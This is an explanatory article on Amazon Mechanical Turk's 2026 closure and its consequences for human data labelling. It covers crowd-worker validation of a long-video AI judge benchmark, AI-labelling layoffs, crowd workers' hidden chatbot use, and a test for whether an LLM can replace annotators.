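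Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) set out the terms of the closure. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, and Amazon approved any work still pending after that. Workers originally had until the same day to confirm how they wanted to receive their money. On 12 November, after that deadline had passed, Amazon announced an extension to 30 November. Workers can consult their transaction history for a record of their earnings until 28 January 2027.

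The closure also affected two other Amazon services: SageMaker Ground Truth, which customers used to get data labelled, and Amazon Augmented AI, which they used to have people review a model's outputs. Customers of both can no longer choose Mechanical Turk's workers and must use their own staff or an outside vendor. Amazon also closed both services to new customers on 30 July, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). Amazon named no official replacement for Mechanical Turk. Pawloski said some insurance and travel companies still depended on the site and were scrambling to find an alternative.

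### A check that nobody can repeat exactly

In the month Mechanical Turk closed, *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) presented a test of how well AI models judge answers about very long videos. The test uses seven video collections of about 100 hours each. For each question, AI models produced a correct answer and four versions with planted visual errors of increasing severity, such as a wrong colour or gesture. The model being tested sees two of the five answers and has to pick the better one. The test has 630 such pairs.

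Islam and Song hired Mechanical Turk workers to check 152 of the 630 pairs, with three workers on each. Workers favoured the intended answer in 93.0% of the 456 ratings, and the majority favoured it for 147 pairs. If the checked pairs are representative, most workers would reject the intended answer for about 21 of the 630 pairs.

Workers had to live in one of five English-speaking countries and have at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of 95% or more and Amazon's Masters qualification. The last three conditions depended on Mechanical Turk's own records, so nobody can recruit from this pool again. Suppose another researcher builds the same test from new videos, hires workers elsewhere and finds 85% agreement. The new videos may be harder to judge, or the workers may be different. To find out, she could first ask the new workers to rate the original 152 pairs. If they reach about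 93% agreement on those, the new videos are the more likely cause of the difference.

Islam and Song compare the 93.0% with the best AI judge's 75.4%, but the workers and the AI judges did different tasks. The workers saw key moments that an AI model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, had picked from the right parts of the videos, with the differences between the answers underlined. The AI judges worked from 128 frames drawn from the whole collection, so they made some of their mistakes because they never saw the right moment. Qwen-3.7-Plus had also helped to verify the test's answers. If it missed something in the video, the workers may have had no chance to notice.

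The workers earned an average of $8.23 an hour, far above the roughly $2 that browser logs had shown a decade earlier. Checking the 152 pairs took them 87 hours.

### Cut off in Kenya, California and elsewhere

Remotasks, Scale AI's labelling platform, left Kenya with even less warning. It e-mailed workers that it was ending operations in their location from 8 March 2024 and gave no specific reason (quoted in Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*). According to CBS News, workers had begun to complain publicly about the platform when it locked them out. Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access the same month.

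Kenyan labellers say Remotasks still owed them money. Its parent company told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. The claim about breaches is hard to reconcile with the e-mail, which mentioned the workers' location but not their conduct.

Direct contracts and staff jobs have ended abruptly too. Goreja (2025), relaying an investigation by WIRED, reports that more than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers for Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025. GlobalLogic employed more of them than any other firm. The Free Press Journal's *Google lays off over 200 contractors working on Gemini and AI Overviews* reports that Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, learned by e-mail that his contract was over and, when he asked why, was told only of a "ramp-down". Some of the raters feared they had trained the systems that replaced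 them.

A month later Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 data labellers who worked on its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts this at a third of the team. xAI wanted fewer generalists and ten times as many specialists, in fields such as medicine and finance.

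The number of workers dismissed does not show whether Gemini or Grok got better or worse afterwards. Even a comparison of the models before and after the dismissals would be hard to interpret, because developers change the training data and methods at the same time as the workforce. Before dismissing its generalists, xAI could have isolated the effect of the workforce change by having generalists and specialists judge the same answers, training a reward model on each group's choices, and comparing the resulting chatbots.

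### Choosing another platform

The best-known comparison of platforms for people who must now recruit elsewhere is about surveys. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared participants from five sources. People recruited through Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers than those from Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of students. A usable participant cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through Qualtrics. Mechanical Turk cost more than Prolific, despite being cheap per answer, because researchers had to throw away so many of the answers.

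A person who reads survey questions carefully may still be a poor judge of a medical answer, so these figures are only a rough guide for data work. Agreement rates from separate labelling projects are an even worse guide. Islam and Song's workers on Mechanical Turk reached an agreement score of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), German speakers hired on Prolific to label hostile comments scored 0.43 on the same scale in the main round. The higher score doesn't mean Mechanical Turk had better workers, because it is easier to agree on an underlined error in a video than on whether a remark about immigration is hostile. To compare two platforms, a requester has to post the same task on both.

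### Workers who hand the task to a chatbot

News stories about the closure repeated the claim that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk's workers had used AI to complete their tasks. The number comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. To detect machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on examples by people and by ChatGPT, and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their answers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model for this task.

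With so few people, even a perfect detector would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The choice of task matters more. Summarising is slow work that a chatbot does easily, and the worker only has to paste text in and out. In 2023, a worker paid a few cents to click "dog" or "other" would have lost time by consulting a chatbot, unless she had software that could read the page and click for her. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to tasks less suited to language models.

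A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate of AI use at about 30% on a summarising task when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. But workers asked not to use AI left more essential information out of their summaries. Requesters might therefore prefer to allow AI if they only want good summaries, but they can't if they want to know how people write or what they like.

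Hidden AI use does particular damage when the workers' job is to check an AI. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with people on 70% of comparisons and with a popular chatbot on 90%. If a third of the workers secretly submit the chatbot's verdicts as their own, the judge's measured agreement with people rises to 77%, even though the judge has not improved.

Ordinary quality checks do little to detect workers who use a chatbot. Islam and Song required a written explanation of at least 20 words and mixed in trivial questions with obvious answers. Workers passed all 40 of the trivial questions. These measures catch people who click at random, but a chatbot could write the explanation and answer most trivial questions. There is no sign that workers on this project used one.

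### When may an LLM replace an annotator?

Some requesters skip the workers and have an LLM label the data openly. They usually justify this by reporting how often the model agrees with people, which leaves open how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the model with what it would replace, namely one more human annotator. For a task with fixed categories it works like this:

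1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the LLM labels the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person, say Ana, aside. On each item, the LLM's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the LLM. Ana's score is the share who chose the same label as Ana.
3. The researcher calculates how often the LLM scored at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana scored at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
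4. A statistical test checks whether the LLM's rate is higher than Ana's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the extra cost and effort of using people.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person, and corrects for the number of tests. If the LLM wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

With three annotators, an LLM has to win against two, and the allowance (ε) can decide the outcome. Suppose the LLM scores better than Ana on 15 of 100 items, worse on 15 and the same on 70. Each then does at least as well as the other 85% of the time. With ε at 0.15, the LLM wins easily (p = 0.004). With ε at 0.10, the result is borderline (p = 0.036), and if the other two annotators gave the same result, the correction in step 5 would turn all three wins into failures. With no allowance, the LLM would not win, because it did no better than Ana overall. An LLM can therefore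 pass without being better than the people it replaces. That is reasonable if it is much cheaper, but readers need to know what allowance the researcher chose.

Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs and four prompting methods on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This count is generous because, with so many combinations, one may pass by luck. A developer who picks the best combination should test it again on fresh items. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old, so newer ones may do better.

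The test uses the human labels as its standard, so an LLM that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will do well. Careless annotators are easier to match, so hiring them for the sample could help an LLM pass. Because LLM judges can agree more with crowd workers than with experts, passing the test against crowd workers doesn't justify replacing experts.

### Hostile comments on German TikTok

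Hakimi and colleagues asked whether software trained on labels from AI works as well as software trained on labels from people. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used an LLM to pick out the 25,974 about immigration. The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

Six people on Prolific labelled 5,000 of these comments. Several people labelled each of 1,200 comments to provide reference labels, and one person labelled each of the other 3,800 to provide training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool. The researchers then trained small classifiers on either the human labels or GPT-5.2's and scored them against the human reference labels.

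| | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used for training | 3,800 | 24,774 |
| Cost of those labels | $316 | $28 |
| Cost per label | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |

The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's full set of labels did better than those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, which also beats the human labels according to the abstract but only matches them according to the introduction.

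The winning classifiers were trained on 6.5 times as many labels, so this result does not mean that one GPT-5.2 label is better than one human label. The human labels were also made quickly. Pay was £9 an hour, based on 20 minutes for 50 comments in the qualifying test, an hour for 200 in the pilot, and three hours for about 1,100 per person in the main round. The main round therefore allowed just under 10 seconds per comment to answer up to two questions, and anyone who needed 15 seconds earned about £5.85 an hour. It is unknown whether slower, better-paid labelling would have closed the gap, but it would have made the human labels even more expensive.

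The way the researchers asked the question affected both human and AI labels. In an early pilot with a single question, annotators barely agreed (0.18 on a similar agreement scale). Hakimi and colleagues then split it in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the pool hostile with the single question and 21.8% with the two questions, and only the two-question version produced the advantage over human labels.

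The researchers note that 21.8% is close to the 21.7% in the human reference labels. But those labels cover 5,000 comments that the researchers chose so that GPT-5.2's single-question version had flagged 40% of them, a higher share than in the full pool. People would probably have called less than 21.7% of the full pool hostile, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was somewhat stricter than they were.

AI labelling spares people from reading thousands of hateful comments for a living, a benefit not counted in the costs. But the other AI versions too readily flagged remarks about border control and competition for jobs. A filter trained on their labels could remove ordinary political arguments, and nobody would have noticed the problem without human labels for comparison.

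### The labels people still supply

In the German study, the researchers judged everything else against labels from a human crowd. To check those labels, an expert relabelled 120 of the reference comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

Nobody manually checked the comments the first LLM discarded. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reread 500 of them, and it found none about immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, the first LLM could have missed about 1,500 relevant comments among the 252,000 it discarded. The two models may also miss the same kinds of comments. The researchers acknowledge that a human check would be stronger.

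Such checks can require very little paid work. The alternative annotator test needs at most 300 labels, with three people each labelling 100 items. At the average pace of the German study, that is just under an hour of work in total, after which a developer might have an LLM label thousands of comments. At the pace of the video workers, it would take 57 hours. A careless answer does more harm here than in a large training set, because the requester uses these answers to decide whether to trust the machine. The requester also needs new human labels whenever the model, the wording of the question or the kind of material changes.
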